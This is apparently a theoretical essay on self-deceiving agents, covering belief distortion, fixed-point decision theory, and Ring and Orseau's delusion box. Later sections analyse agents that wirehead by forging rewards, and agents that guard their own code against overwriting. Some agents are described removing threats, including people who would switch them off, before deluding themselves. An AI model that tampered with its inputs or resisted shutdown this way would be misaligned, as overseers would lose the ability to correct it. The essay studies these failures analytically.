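q(s) = p(s) · exp( u(s)/θ ) / Σₛ′ p(s′) · exp( u(s′)/θ )

The agent multiplies each true probability by a factor that grows exponentially with utility, then rescales the results to sum to one. If all outcomes are equally good, the factors are equal and the belief stays accurate. As θ falls towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the best outcome whose true probability is above zero.

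Caplin and Leahy use this to explain procrastination. Suppose that doing a task now lowers an agent's utility by 1. If the agent waits, it is equally likely to be free next time, when the loss is ½, or busy, in which case it has to do the task later at a loss of 2. The expected loss from waiting is 1.25. With θ = 1, the agent comes to believe that it has an 82 per cent chance of being free, which reduces the loss it expects from waiting to 0.77. Adding the penalty for distorting its beliefs raises that figure to about 0.99, which is still slightly below 1, so the agent waits.

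For a single day at the bridge, a safe crossing has utility 1 and a collapse has utility 0. With θ = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of a safe crossing by e², or about 7.39. The odds rise from 9:1 to about 66.5:1, and the probability rises from 0.9 to about 0.985. An agent that thought only about today would cross even with a true belief. But 0.985 is above 0.976, the probability threshold at which crossing every day becomes better than always taking the detour. If the agent plans its future with the belief it adopted for today, it will value daily crossing at about 8.7 and keep crossing until the bridge collapses.

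Caplin and Leahy describe a similar slide in agents that don't foresee how a choice will change their beliefs. In this pattern, which salespeople call the foot in the door, an agent accepts a small gamble, becomes more hopeful about it, and then accepts a larger one that it would have refused at the start.

Looking ahead doesn't stop the bridge agent from crossing. Suppose it considers crossing once and taking the detour from then on, and it tilts its belief according to all the utility that depends on the outcome. A safe crossing now has a utility of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the chosen probability of a collapse falls below one in a hundred million. The penalty for that distortion is only about 0.05, since even complete certainty that the bridge is safe would carry a penalty of just 0.5 × ln(1/0.9). After subtracting the penalty, the agent values the crossing at about 8.15, compared with 8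 for the detour, although the crossing's actual value is 7.38. Higher stakes make this agent less careful, because they raise the benefit of a hopeful belief and leave the penalty almost unchanged.

If an outcome's true probability is zero, the agent also gives it zero probability, just as an outcome with zero prior probability stays at zero under Bayesian updating. Giving it any positive probability would also make the relative entropy infinite. But when beliefs are unconstrained, an agent can become certain of a percept that its old belief ruled out. Caplin and Leahy give the example of American football fans, who can't easily fantasise about winning the World Cup once their team is out. Brunnermeier and Parker assume the same limit. In their model, a person can believe that a given number will win the lottery but can't believe they will win without a ticket.

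The limit restrains hope for impossible goods but does little to stop agents from dismissing possible dangers. As the bridge example shows, an agent with a one-in-ten chance of dying can dismiss that risk almost entirely for a small penalty. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people may treat a possible event as impossible. For safety, it would be better if the limit mainly stopped agents from dismissing possible dangers.

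Self-deception of this kind can also be hard to detect from an agent's choices. An agent that picks the best beliefs for each action values an action at θ · ln Σₛ p(s) · exp(u(s)/θ). An agent with accurate beliefs and a strong taste for risk could rank actions by the same formula. Caplin and Leahy therefore suggest collecting data on beliefs as well as choices. As an example of such data for people, they cite a 1968 study in which Knox and Inkster interviewed racetrack bettors and found that those who had just placed a bet rated their horse's chances higher than those still waiting in line to bet.

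### Beliefs that make themselves true

So far the hopeful belief has been false, and the agent has gained from the feeling. Confidence can also change the odds. Suppose an agent runs a fundraising appeal, and donors can see how likely it thinks the appeal is to succeed. They don't want to waste money on a lost cause, so they give more when it is confident. Let the true probability of success be

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

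where p is the agent's own probability of success. If the agent believes 0.6, the appeal succeeds with probability 0.648. If it believes 0.3, the appeal succeeds with probability 0.216. Both beliefs are wrong, and correcting either one changes the odds again.

Abram Demski's *FixDT* (2023) sets out a decision theory for such cases. The name, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant, is short for "fixed-point decision theory". The agent starts with a map from each set of probabilities it might adopt to the probabilities that would then hold, rather than with a single set of probabilities. It has to adopt a fixed point of the map, which is a belief that remains accurate once the agent holds it. Demski calls this requirement the epistemic constraint. Among the fixed points, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility. For an ordinary belief about something the agent can't influence,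 the map is constant and has only one fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose.

For the appeal, the condition f(p) = p rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The appeal fails if the agent is sure it will fail, because nobody gives, and succeeds if the agent is sure it will succeed. A FixDT agent that wants the money picks p = 1.

This is not delusion, because the agent expects success and gets it, so its believed value equals its actual value. The agent doesn't override its evidence either, since everything it knows about the donors fits a belief of 0, 0.5 or 1 equally well. Each would be accurate if the agent held it. Someone who calls failure the realistic prediction therefore has no better evidence than someone who predicts success. The agent would be too optimistic at 0.3 and too pessimistic at 0.8, where the true figure is 0.896.

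An agent that judges by its current understanding of the donors correctly predicts that moving from 0 to 1 will turn certain failure into certain success, so it has a sound reason to move.

Some maps have no fixed point. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half. Any probability below one half makes the sentence true and any other makes it false, so none is accurate. Demski avoids this by requiring the map to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point if the set of available beliefs is also closed and bounded. The agent can then only approximate such a sentence, using a map that drops steeply from near 1 to near 0 around one half. Demski defends this as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself.

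The theory's larger aim is to do without a separate list of actions. If an engineer wires a robot's motor to run whenever the robot believes the motor will run, then choosing to run the motor is just choosing one self-fulfilling belief over another. On this view, typing a sentence is no different in kind from raising money by being confident, because in both cases something outside the agent responds to what the agent expects.

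### Learning which beliefs come true

All this assumes the agent knows the map. A real agent would have to learn it, and Demski is pessimistic about that because an agent sees only what happens under the belief it actually holds.

Suppose the fundraiser has two hypotheses about the donors: the correct map, f, and a gloomier one, g(p) = p/2, whose only fixed point is 0. The agent uses a weighted average of the two maps. With equal weights, the average's only fixed point is 0, so the agent has to believe that the appeal will fail. The appeal then fails, as both hypotheses predicted, so neither gains weight. Another fixed point appears only when f has at least 80 per cent of the weight, and repeated failures never move the agent towards that figure. The false hypothesis survives because its weight keeps the agent's belief at 0, where both hypotheses predict failure and the agent can't test one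 against the other.

Whether an agent can learn a fixed point also depends on what happens at nearby beliefs. If the fundraiser believes 0.98, the appeal succeeds with probability 0.999, so over many appeals the results push its belief up towards 1. If it believes 0.52, the true probability is 0.53, so the results push its belief away from 0.5. Demski calls points like 0 and 1 attractive and points like 0.5 repulsive, and suggests that agents can learn the attractive ones. Learning those is enough in this example, but in others the attractive points may be terrible and the repulsive ones wonderful.

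Demski illustrates the bad case with an imaginary news network that forecasts bank runs. Its reports can start runs, and each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than it forecast. Honest reporters therefore raise their forecasts, which leads to still more runs. The network's executives consider cutting every forecast by 10 per cent to counter this. Demski objects that the published numbers would no longer be probabilities in any useful sense, since nobody would be trying to make them accurate, and that viewers who noticed the policy could add the 10 per cent back.

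A reviewer of Demski's post is more hopeful and sees little wrong with using only attractive fixed points. The reviewer sketches an agent that watches two switches, one of which follows its beliefs while the other behaves like a fair coin. If the agent picks an attractive fixed point, it gradually learns from the record of past positions which switch it controls, and it ends up controlling the right one. The sketch covers only one simple case, but it shows that the problem isn't hopeless in general.

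Another objection, from the follow-up post *Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026), is that a FixDT agent has to find every fixed point of all its beliefs together before it can act. The post considers a method that needs less computation, taken from active inference, a theory that treats goals as beliefs held at an artificially high level. Suppose a runner has a 36 per cent chance of winning a race with training and a 4 per cent chance without, and expects to train with a probability of 25 per cent. The runner's overall chance of winning is then 12 per cent. If the runner insists on believing it is 28 per cent, the expected probability of training has to rise to 75 per cent to keep the beliefs consistent. If the belief about training is self-fulfilling, the runner becomes more likely to train.

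The method fails when the runner aims too high. No amount of training makes a 50 per cent belief in winning consistent, so holding it would require a false belief, perhaps that training works better than it does, and the error could spread to other beliefs. The post's remedy is to raise the belief in winning only very gently. Beliefs that rest on strong evidence would then hardly move, while the belief about how much the runner will train, which comes true either way, would change. The post doesn't prove that this works, and it includes the caveat that such an agent might get stuck at a mediocre fixed point.

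### Useful falsehoods

Some false beliefs benefit an agent because of their effect on others. For example, a trader has to sell a boat by Friday to repay a loan of 200, or the lender will take the boat. The only buyer would pay up to 250 but can read the trader's beliefs, and offers slightly more than the trader thinks it owes. If the trader correctly believes that it owes 200, it sells for a little over 200 and keeps almost nothing after repaying the loan. If it can make itself believe that it owes 240, it sells for a little over 240 and keeps about 40.

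The false belief works as a commitment device, which restricts an agent's later choices so that others have to adjust. A trader that thinks it owes 240 will refuse 210, and the buyer knows it. The trader can foresee this before changing its belief, so an agent that judges changes realistically would deceive itself here, even if its utility function places no value on believing that it owes more.

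FixDT forbids the move because the loan is 200 whatever the trader believes, so 200 is the only belief about it that remains accurate. The epistemic constraint costs the trader about 40, and someone who judges rationality by results may take that as an argument against the constraint.

An agent without the constraint, however, will believe anything if the reward is large enough. A mind-reader might offer to make the greenhouse robot's next ten forecasts come true if the robot first becomes certain that the frost on the glass in front of it isn't there. Even a robot that cared only about having accurate beliefs would do better by accepting, because it would get ten true beliefs in exchange for one false one. Most people would still call it irrational to deny frost in plain view. A FixDT robot turns the offer down because the frost is there whatever the robot believes.

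The false belief can also cause practical problems. The trader may use it in other decisions and sell its tools to cover 40 of debt that doesn't exist. If the buyer has only 220, the trader will reject an offer it should accept. Buyers who learn that traders inflate their debts will start to discount the debts traders report. Once every trader inflates its debts, the advantage may disappear while the false beliefs keep causing mistakes. If the trader can instead sign a contract that makes selling below 240 expensive, it gets the same bargaining power and keeps its true belief.

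If no contract is available, the trader could limit the damage by choosing a temporary belief. The new belief can specify how the trader responds to later percepts, so the trader might arrange for a friend to tell it the true debt after the sale, and make sure beforehand that it will believe the friend. But a buyer who can read the trader's beliefs may also learn about the friend and ask to speak to them before making an offer.

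## The delusion box: agents that corrupt their own inputs

An agent can also tamper with its percepts instead of its beliefs. The greenhouse robot might insert a small program between the thermometer and its processor that makes every night look mild. In 2011, Ring and Orseau gave AIXI-like agents a delusion box and asked which goals would lead an agent to use it.

### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the actual world, which responds to actions and sends out observations. Each observation passes through the delusion box before reaching the agent. The box is a function d: O → O, where O is the set of possible observations. If the inner environment sends o, the agent receives d(o).

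Each action is a pair (d, a), where d is a program the agent writes for the box to run at that step and a is an ordinary action in the inner environment. The box starts with a program that changes nothing, and the agent may send a new one at every step. The robot could send a program that adds ten degrees to every reading without losing any information, because it can subtract the ten again. If it sent a program that always reports 18 degrees and a full bed of living plants, it would learn nothing about the greenhouse.

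The inner environment can't read d, so the world doesn't react to the tampering. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored long enough to find out. They write P(DB) for the agent's probability that the box exists, and assume this is as high as necessary for each argument.

They compare four agents, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

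| Agent | Utility at a step | Weight of future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Equal for the next m steps, then zero |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Halves with every step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | Equal for the next m steps, then zero |
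| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with the history | All on the step m steps ahead |

### The reward-seeking agent

The reward is part of the observation, so a very short program can replace it with 1 and leave everything else unchanged. An agent that is sure the box exists has an obvious reason to send that program, while one that is unsure has to compare two gambles.

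Let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Measure value as average reward per step, so that a perfect future is worth 1. An agent that tries the box gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't:

value of using the box ≥ P(DB) · 1

An agent that leaves the box alone gets r̄ if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't:

value of not using it ≤ P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄)

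Using the box is certainly better once the first bound exceeds the second:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄)

P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, for r̄ = 0.5 and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for r̄ = 0.9. An agent that already does well has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be surer that the box is there.

Both bounds assume the worst case for using the box, in which a failed attempt yields no reward and a world without a box gives full reward. The agent may therefore start using the box much sooner. Suppose it expects an average reward of r̄ without using the box, whether or not one exists, and sending a program to a box that isn't there lowers that average by only c. It then uses the box once P(DB) exceeds c/(1 − r̄ + c). With c = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.09 for r̄ = 0.5 and 0.33 for r̄ = 0.9.

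The derivation doesn't show that P(DB) will ever get that high. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments", not theorems and proofs. Hibbard adds that an agent can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, but it may not explore. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with software that runs AIXI-like agents in small mazes, describes an agent that starts out believing the neighbouring squares are probably traps. It would lose 5 points per step for ever in a trap but only 1 per step by waiting, so it stays in its corner for the whole run and never finds out that there are no traps. An agent with similar suspicions about the delusion box would never learn that the box works.

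If the agent does learn about the box, intelligence won't stop it from using the box. Hibbard points out that the argument applies however the agent computes its probabilities. Ring and Orseau remark that even a Gödel machine, a proposed design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile, would use the box. The proof requirement wouldn't prevent this, because using the box is worthwhile by the agent's own standard.

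Aslanides also built a wireheading demonstration. The maze contains a dispenser that gives reward and a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent steps on the tile, every later percept carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser as normal until the tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. After that, every action brings the same reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful. The demonstration illustrates the argument but doesn't test it much, because the agent heads for the tile only if its model already includes the tile. With rewards that large, a detour to the tile would also be worthwhile at almost any probability of success, whereas Ring and Orseau's rewards never exceed 1.

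Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and still receives information from the world. The robot could read a reward of 1 every morning and still know that its plants were dead. The usual comparison is with James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiment, in which rats could press a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the delusion box is a precise analogy to that experiment only for reward-seeking agents. The other three agents have no reward signal, so for them the comparison is an extrapolation.

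### Goals defined over observations

The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to satisfy some condition as soon as possible. Let n be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy it, and let l be the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal without the box. Because the weights halve at every step, faking the sequence is worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻ⁿ, and doing the work is worth 2⁻ˡ. The agent uses the box, at the latest, when

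P(DB) > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ

If the robot's goal is to observe a ripe tomato, a single forged observation is enough, so n = 1. If growing one takes 80 days, with one step per day, the threshold is 2⁻⁷⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²³. The agent would attempt the forgery at those odds even if failure meant never seeing a tomato. The threshold is so low mainly because the halving makes a tomato in 80 days worth almost nothing. If growing the tomato took only two days, the threshold would be one half.

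Critics object that a pattern in an agent's observations isn't what programmers normally mean by a goal. Someone who wants tomatoes wants them to exist, and an agent that seeks such a pattern was never seeking tomatoes. On this view, the result follows from the definition. The objection also applies to the reward-seeking agent, since its utility comes entirely from its inputs, as LessWrong's *Delusion box* explains.

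I think the objection succeeds against the label "goal-seeking" but leaves a practical problem.

A designer who wants real tomatoes still has to write some function of the robot's history. The program d is part of the agent's action, so the history shows which observations the agent forged. Ring and Orseau's goal function depends only on observations, so it ignores this evidence of tampering. Hibbard's remedy computes utility from a learned model of the world and depends on both actions and observations.

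The prediction-seeking agent has no external goal. It considers deterministic environments and always predicts the observation with the most weight behind it, so each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰, the agent can make about 30 errors before it has learned everything it needs. But if the environments with a box have a combined weight of 2⁻⁶, the agent needs only about six errors to become convinced that there is a box. It can then program the box to show a row of zeros and never make another error.

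Unlike the reward-seeking agent, this agent and the goal-seeking one have to replace the observation itself, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau therefore consider them closer to human drug users.

### Why knowledge is harder to fake

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make ρ(h) small by getting a history that rules out as many environments as possible. Suppose the robot has 16 equally likely hypotheses, one for each possible pattern of frost over the next four nights, and all of them include a box. If it watches the real thermometer for four nights, only one hypothesis remains, so ρ(h) falls to 1/16. If it makes the box report a mild night every time, all 16 hypotheses predict the same four reports, so none is ruled out and ρ(h) stays at 1.

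The robot gains no knowledge by having the box print a more elaborate fake input, such as the digits of π, because the robot's own program produces those digits and every hypothesis with a box therefore predicts them. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would add. He suspects, but isn't certain, that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial goal with this property.

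Ring and Orseau conclude only that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent won't use the box *consistently*. The agent has no reason to avoid a program that swaps "frost" and "mild", because the swap loses no information, and an agent that isn't sure whether there is a box may learn something by trying it. The conclusion is also limited to an agent that already forecasts correctly but still measures its knowledge by the original weights. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly but don't prove it.

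Randomness causes a more serious problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that the result holds only if the box cannot generate every observation at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict its environment. A box with a source of randomness could surprise the agent endlessly. Orseau concedes in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a television showing static forever, which he says one could well call self-delusion.

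Aslanides reproduced this failure by placing a tile that emits random percepts next to the agent's starting position. Two agents that value improbable percepts stayed beside it and stopped exploring. A third agent, which values the expected change in its own hypotheses, ignored the noise and explored the maze. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* draws the same contrast between entropy-seeking agents, which noise distracts, and information-seeking agents, which try to tell environments apart.

 

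An agent that values improbable percepts will watch tosses of a fair coin for ever, because each result has a probability of only one half. But an information-seeking agent gains nothing from the tosses if all its hypotheses already assign heads a probability of one half, because no result shifts any weight between them. For the same reason, it gains nothing from a delusion box that feeds it dice rolls. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

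Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard is less convinced, because such an agent's utility function is very specialised and people will want agents that do other things. In the greenhouse example, a robot designed only to gain knowledge might let the plants freeze to learn what happens.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

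The agents discussed so far can't die, so they risk nothing by ignoring the world. In the companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let agents change their own code in an environment that can read the code but not alter it. They used this setting to introduce the Simpleton Gambit, which tests whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment.

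In the gambit, the environment offers the agent more reward than it could get in any other way if the agent turns itself into a program that can only repeat some default action. The environment can read the agent's code, so it can check that the agent has done this. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out that a utility-maximising agent accepts, but that it does very badly if it has mistaken a false offer for a real one. Suppose the agent from the bridge example, which can earn 8 by always taking the detour, receives an offer of 1 a day for ever, worth 10. If a false offer yields nothing, the agent should accept when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the offer is genuine.

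In the delusion-box paper, the environment can write the agent's code as well as read it. The code is stored in the inner environment, but an infinitely fast device outside that environment runs it. Each action now has three parts: a program for the box, an ordinary action, and the code that the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run, which may differ from the code the agent proposed. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, this agent predicts what the new code would do and scores the results with its original utility function.

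Ring and Orseau then define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. It explores only to spot danger, and may stop too early. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

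According to Statement 6, the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent under two conditions. First, the only programs that can ever run are the original agent and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action, makes the box output 0, and proposes itself as the next program. Second, the observation has enough room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, alongside the forged reward. The agent can then fake its reward without losing any information that would help it stay alive.

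The argument shows that the two agents have the same utility at every step. If the original code is running, it sets the box to output a reward of 1, because anything less would not be optimal. If the reward is 1, the original code must be running, because the simpleton always produces 0. So the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. (The survival agent's definition refers to the code after the current step and the argument to the code before it, but this makes little difference over a long horizon.)

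Suppose that each night the robot can either tend the plants, with a 5 per cent chance that something overwrites its code, or guard its own hardware, with a 1 per cent chance. Over a long enough horizon, it can expect about 20 nights of full reward if it gardens and about 100 if it stands guard. The plants' condition no longer directly affects its reward, so the robot will look after them only if neglecting them would put its code at risk, for example because the owner would reprogram it.

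Ring and Orseau believe the result has a more general meaning and that real reward-seeking agents could behave like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. The first condition makes this doubtful as it stands. Suppose a third program could run that did nothing except set the reward to 1. If nothing threatened that program, the reward-seeking agent would become it just as readily, while the survival agent would resist losing its original code. The reward-seeking agent only needs to preserve something that keeps the reward at 1, which need not be its own code.

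The inference from optimal agents to learning agents is also weak. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will behave much like the optimal one and match it in the limit. But their survival agent can stop exploring permanently, and an agent that has to learn which actions are fatal may die before it gets there.

For the other agents, using the box can conflict with surviving. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its real observations to fake its goal, but it may need them to notice threats. It might first find a safe place to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also pursue the goal without the box, unless that is more dangerous than using it. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar dilemma, because watching for danger means making prediction errors.

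The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because a simpleton can't choose informative actions. The threat of death makes it more cautious, but it doesn't turn into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this with a related agent that earns 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. It must keep its code intact to be surprised, but intact code doesn't guarantee surprises, so it still has to look for them.

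## Why a self-deluded agent may drift toward its death

Once an agent has made itself certain of a perfect future, nothing in its calculations counts against dying any more, although it doesn't want to die. This applies to the hedonistic agent, which uses the new belief to judge a change of belief. The argument starts just after the agent has made the change.

A self-deluded agent first stops taking precautions. Suppose the bridge agent can use a rope that halves the risk of death on each crossing but lowers the reward for a safe crossing to 0.99. At the true risk of 0.1, crossing every day is worth 6.49 with the rope and 4.74 without it. An agent that has set its believed risk to zero values these options at 9.9 and 10, so it leaves the rope behind. It would make the same mistake without being certain of its safety, as long as it believed the risk was below about one in 490.

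If the agent can set all its probabilities, it may come to believe that every action leads to the best possible future. Every action then has a believed value of 10, so the value equation no longer ranks them and the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks the bridge or the detour at random, it runs a 5 per cent risk of death each day and has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 days. The agents in Ring and Orseau's model break ties lexicographically, so they would choose "bridge" over "detour" every day. If the detour's name came first alphabetically, the same rule would keep the agent on the safe road.

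Warnings don't help the deluded agent. When the bridge sways, an honest agent assigns a higher probability to the hypothesis that the bridge is weak, but in the deluded agent that probability stays at zero. Even if the deluded agent had left the hypothesis a small probability, it could overwrite its belief again whenever a warning lowered its believed value, and by its own standard it would have a reason to do so.

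But the bridge is as weak as before. The agent is more likely than not to be dead by the seventh crossing, and its chance of surviving 20 crossings is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

Everitt and colleagues remark that once an agent has deluded itself by replacing its utility function, its actions in the world may be arbitrarily bad. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, and in milder cases it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which outcome to expect. Their agent can still foresee danger because it keeps its beliefs, whereas an agent that has changed its beliefs may have removed the danger from its forecasts.

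### Agents that would not drift

The hedonistic agent takes no precautions before it deludes itself, because under its new belief there is nothing to guard against. An agent that predicts with its current belief and wants to survive to enjoy the delusion would take precautions first.

Suppose such an agent earns 0.8 a day as long as it watches a dangerous slope above its house, and so honestly expects a value of 8. If it deludes itself, it will expect 10, but it will stop watching, and falling rocks will then kill it with probability 0.1 a day. Each morning it is alive, it adds the value it expects to a score, discounted by a factor of 0.9 a day. If it stays honest, it scores 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. If it deludes itself at once, it scores 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 53, because it has only a 90 per cent chance of reaching each next morning. But if it can spend five days building a wall that stops the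 rocks before deluding itself, it scores about 92.

This agent makes itself safe before it deludes itself, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent might hide or remove threats before using the delusion box. That could be worse for everyone else than an agent drifting toward its death, since the threats may include people who would switch the agent off.

An agent may also live on because its false beliefs have nothing to do with safety. Suppose the bridge agent keeps its true estimate of the risk and persuades itself only that the detour will pay 1 a day from tomorrow. Crossing once today is worthwhile if the risk p satisfies

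(1 − p) · (1 + 0.9V) > 0.8 + 0.9V

where V is the value it expects from tomorrow on. With V = 8, this gives the honest agent's threshold of 2.4 per cent. With V = 10, p has to be below 2 per cent. The happily deluded agent is slightly *more* careful than an honest one, because it thinks it has more to lose.

The agent isn't guaranteed to be indifferent among actions, either. It needs only one action that seems to lead to a perfect future, and that action may be the detour.

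An agent that keeps a small probability of danger and doesn't overwrite its belief again can correct that belief from evidence, but it may do so too late. Suppose the agent gives odds of a million to one against the bridge being weak. A weak bridge sways on half of all crossings and a sound one on 5 per cent. If the bridge is weak, the agent would need about 19 crossings on average to return to even odds, and it has less than a one in seven chance of surviving that many.

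Finally, the hazards may be real, but someone else may protect the agent from them. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* points out that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago if the parents hadn't taken precautions and watched them.

### Death as missing probability

In the bridge example, death means a reward of 0 for ever. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares this with a second way of representing death, as missing probability.

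For a given sequence of actions, a semimeasure ν gives each finite sequence of percepts x a number ν(x), the probability that the agent's percepts begin with x. The empty sequence gets at most 1. For every x, ν(x) must be at least as large as the sum of ν(xe) over all possible next percepts e. In an ordinary probability measure, the empty sequence gets exactly 1 and the two sides are always equal. The shortfall at a single step, after history h and action a, is

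L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

AIXI has to use semimeasures because some of the programs among its hypotheses stop producing output, and no algorithm can find and remove them all.

Martin and colleagues define L as the probability of dying at a given step. A policy can choose an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. L can represent any sequence of death risks.

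Their Theorem 5 shows that the two representations of death are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward. For any environment μ with missing probability, there is a second environment μ′ that adds a death percept with a reward of 0. This percept arrives with the probability missing from μ, and after its first appearance it arrives at every step. The value of a policy is a sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by its probability. The terms that μ′ adds are all 0 and the others stay the same, so every policy has the same value in both environments. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though its program doesn't specify that reward.

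This suggests an answer to the question that Everitt and colleagues left open. An agent whose utility function always returns 1 scores 1 for every percept. It has reason to resist shutdown if it expects its percepts to end, which would score 0, but not if it expects an endless run of blank percepts, each of which would also score 1.

Death has an implicit reward of 0, so it can be the worst outcome or the best, depending on the other rewards. AIμ is a version of AIXI that knows the true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, and at least one action has a value other than 0, AIμ will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

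This is odd, because subtracting a constant from every reward normally lowers every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a designer subtracts 2 from the bridge agent's rewards, so that the detour gives a reward of −1.2 and a safe crossing gives −1. The agent can also jump into the river, which would certainly kill it.

| Option | Original rewards | Minus 2, death still pays 0 | Minus 2, death pays −2 a day |
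|---|---|---|---|
| Detour every day | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Cross every day | 4.74 | −4.74 | −15.26 |
| Jump | 0 | 0 | −20 |

In the middle column, death keeps its implicit reward of 0, and the agent jumps. In the last column, the designer has added an explicit death state and lowered its reward along with the others, which restores the original ranking.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose giving agents negative rewards as a safeguard. Such an agent would destroy itself once it became able to, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to die. The safeguard could also fail if the agent can set its own probabilities, because it could then reach a value of 0 without dying.

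### The sign of reward when the agent sets its beliefs

When rewards are positive, the missing probability, which represents death, adds nothing to the value the agent expects. An agent that judges a change in its beliefs by the new belief will therefore move all of this probability to good percepts and become certain that it will survive.

When rewards are negative, every percept the agent expects lowers its believed value. That value is highest, at 0, when the agent assigns no probability to any percept, which means it is certain it is about to die.

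The agent in Theorem 8 has accurate beliefs and takes a lethal action *because* the action is lethal. The belief-setting agent doesn't need a lethal action, because it can believe that it will die today whatever it does. It can then take the detour and get home safely. The next percept contradicts its belief, but the belief covers every history, so the agent now expects to die at the next step instead. Since every action seems to have the same value, it may drift into danger just like an agent that expects paradise.

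If the agent can change only the bridge's probability of collapse, it ends up on the bridge whether its rewards are positive or negative. With the original rewards, it crosses because it expects to be safe. If 2 is subtracted from each reward, it sets the probability of collapse to 1 and crosses because it expects to die.

The agent can believe that its death is imminent only if its probabilities may sum to less than one, or if its possible percepts include a death percept with a reward of 0. Otherwise, its best option is to become certain of the least bad percept, which in the example is a safe crossing every day, with a believed value of −10. If the agent can believe in a future with a positive total reward, that belief has a higher value than the belief in death.

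### What survivors learn

An agent can become too confident of its survival without tampering with anything. Suppose it starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, one with a 10 per cent risk of death at each step and one with no risk. Each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of danger by 0.9. After 20 steps, it gives the safe hypothesis a weight of 1/(1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 89 per cent, even if the danger is real. The only evidence that could favour the risky hypothesis is the agent's own death, which it can't learn from.

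Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any environment μ with some risk of death, let μₙₒᵣₘ be the same environment without death, in which the percept probabilities at each step are scaled up proportionally to sum to one. By Theorem 10, the ratio of the agent's belief in μ to its belief in μₙₒᵣₘ never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that carried a risk of death. By Theorem 11, if μ is computable, the probability AIXI assigns to dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk.

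Theorem 11 describes a limit that few agents would survive long enough to approach. With a constant 10 per cent risk of death, the chance of surviving for ever is zero. The shift in Theorem 10, however, starts immediately and can soon change what an agent does.

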